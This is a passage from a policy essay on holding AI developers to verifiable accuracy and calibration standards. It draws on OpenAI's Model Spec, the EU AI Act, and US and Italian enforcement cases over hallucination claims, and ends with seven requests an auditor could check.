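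Developers' published rules are useful because a company can't easily object to a standard it wrote. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, a model should give no answer rather than a wrong one, but most benchmarks reward the opposite.

However, the Model Spec only ranks the outcomes, which doesn't settle when a model should decline to answer. Under the answering rule, the threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with how useful a right answer is. A model that guessed at almost everything and one that declined almost everything could both fit the ranking. Outsiders could ask OpenAI to state the threshold it aims for, perhaps with a higher one for medicine than for trivia.

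Its examples are more specific. On a difficult competition problem, a model breaks the rules if it confidently gives a wrong solution or immediately replies that the question is too hard. A model that tries several approaches and then admits failure has only "minor issues". An auditor could turn examples like these into tests. The document also advises a model to mention its uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. This is a good principle but hard to grade.

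OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026. According to the release notes, the new version has a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on questions with false premises. It also drops older guidance written for models that didn't reason before answering. An auditor should therefore name the version it is testing against. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic also asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and likewise sets no numerical target.

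OpenAI has begun to measure how well its models follow its own rules, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test with 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The test is a good start, but it averages fewer than three prompts per point, so it can't show much about how models express uncertainty. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also had the highest score of the models tested. Guo and Wolfe had people check the prompts and grading instructions, and they warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. A separate score for expressing uncertainty, based on several hundred prompts and an outside grader, would be much more informative.

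### What the law can require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring results. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use to state the accuracy figures. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to National Law Review, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

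Article 15 covers only particular uses, so most everyday questions to a general assistant would fall outside it. It also sets no minimum accuracy. The technical standards that explain how to comply are still to come, so campaigners have a good opportunity to press for standards that require separate figures for errors, declined questions and calibration. If the standards require only accuracy, they will reward guessing, as the benchmarks do.

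In the United States, authorities have mostly acted against false claims about accuracy. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's office announced a settlement after its investigation found that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and did not have to pay a penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

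The settlement is a useful model for demands about published results. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces has to either explain clearly what its accuracy measures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It also has to tell customers about known risks and give them what they need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy. The terms last five years.

A rate of severe hallucinations below 1 per 100,000 notes would be very hard to substantiate. If an auditor checked $n$ notes and found no severe hallucinations, the 95% upper limit on the true rate would be about $3/n$. The auditor would therefore have to check about 300,000 notes without finding one to support the claim. After 10,000 clean notes, the true rate could still be 30 per 100,000.

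The later case against Workado followed the same logic, though its product is a detector of AI-written text, not an assistant. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025) reports that the company advertised 98% accuracy, while independent testing found 53% on general content. The order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, bars Workado from making effectiveness claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence.

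It is unclear how willing the federal government is to bring such cases. In July 2025, it told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review investigations and past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. But the FTC hasn't stopped bringing cases. DLA Piper (2026) counted three over deceptive AI marketing since April 2025.

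Enforcing laws against false claims could, on its own, make developers say less, because a company that publishes no error rate can't be accused of publishing a false one. Enforcement works better when benchmarks, customers or regulators also require an error rate.

Italy's cases show how pressure can end in a standard disclaimer. The Italian Competition Authority had criticised DeepSeek's English notice "AI-generated, for reference only" as too generic, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*. In April 2026, the authority closed its investigations of DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI without finding an infringement (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). All three companies agreed to place permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window and give clearer information before people sign up. DeepSeek also promised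 to invest in reducing hallucinations.

A readable warning is an improvement, but a permanent notice doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The authority could have obtained more by asking the companies to publish error rates in Italian every six months.

### Requests that an auditor could verify

The following requests make the demand for results specific enough for an auditor to check. They apply to the product ordinary users get, because a developer's test interface may have different safeguards.

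1. **Publish how many questions the assistant gets right, gets wrong and declines, by subject and language.** An auditor would use private questions, including some that have no answer, and repeat the test after each major update. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points, though each subject or language needs its own large sample. The objection is that gradable questions would get most of the developers' attention, while advice and explanations got less.

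2. **Report scores at several error penalties, with and without the rule in the question.** Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 would cover uses from trivia to fairly serious decisions. These runs are cheap. Several scores are harder to advertise than one, however, and a developer will quote whichever looks best.

3. **Publish the share of claims that have a citation and the share of cited claims that the source supports.** The first figure stops a developer from improving the second by citing only the easiest claims. If people check 400 random claims and 70% have support, the margin is about 4.5 points. Checking is slow, and even careful reviewers sometimes disagree about whether a page supports a sentence.

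4. **Report how often flagged and unflagged claims are false.** A disclaimer on every answer would fail this test, because it flags everything and separates nothing. The figures could embarrass a developer whose flags are useful, since most flags fall on true claims when errors are rare. Some might remove their flags rather than publish them, so the auditor should also show how many errors the flags catch.

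5. **Publish the Brier score and AUROC of the model's stated confidence.** This keeps reliable stated confidence on the agenda while developers rely on partial measures. An auditor can test percentages now and should add ordinary wording, for instance by asking readers how likely each answer sounds to be right. Readers differ in how they take a phrase such as "I think", so the results for wording would be rougher and cost more to collect.

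6. **Show the evidence behind any confidence score in the product.** Next to the score, or one click away, users should find the type of question it covers, the number of graded cases, the test date and the model version. The auditor can inspect the graded cases and rerun a sample. Retesting after every update takes work, and small companies may drop their scores to avoid it. That would be a real loss only where the scores had been accurate.

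7. **Keep the data behind every public accuracy claim and give auditors access to it.** The Workado order already requires the company to keep such evidence, and the Pieces settlement allows for an outside auditor. Medical and legal records would need protection, which limits what an auditor can publish. This request also does nothing about a developer that makes no claims, so it depends on the others.
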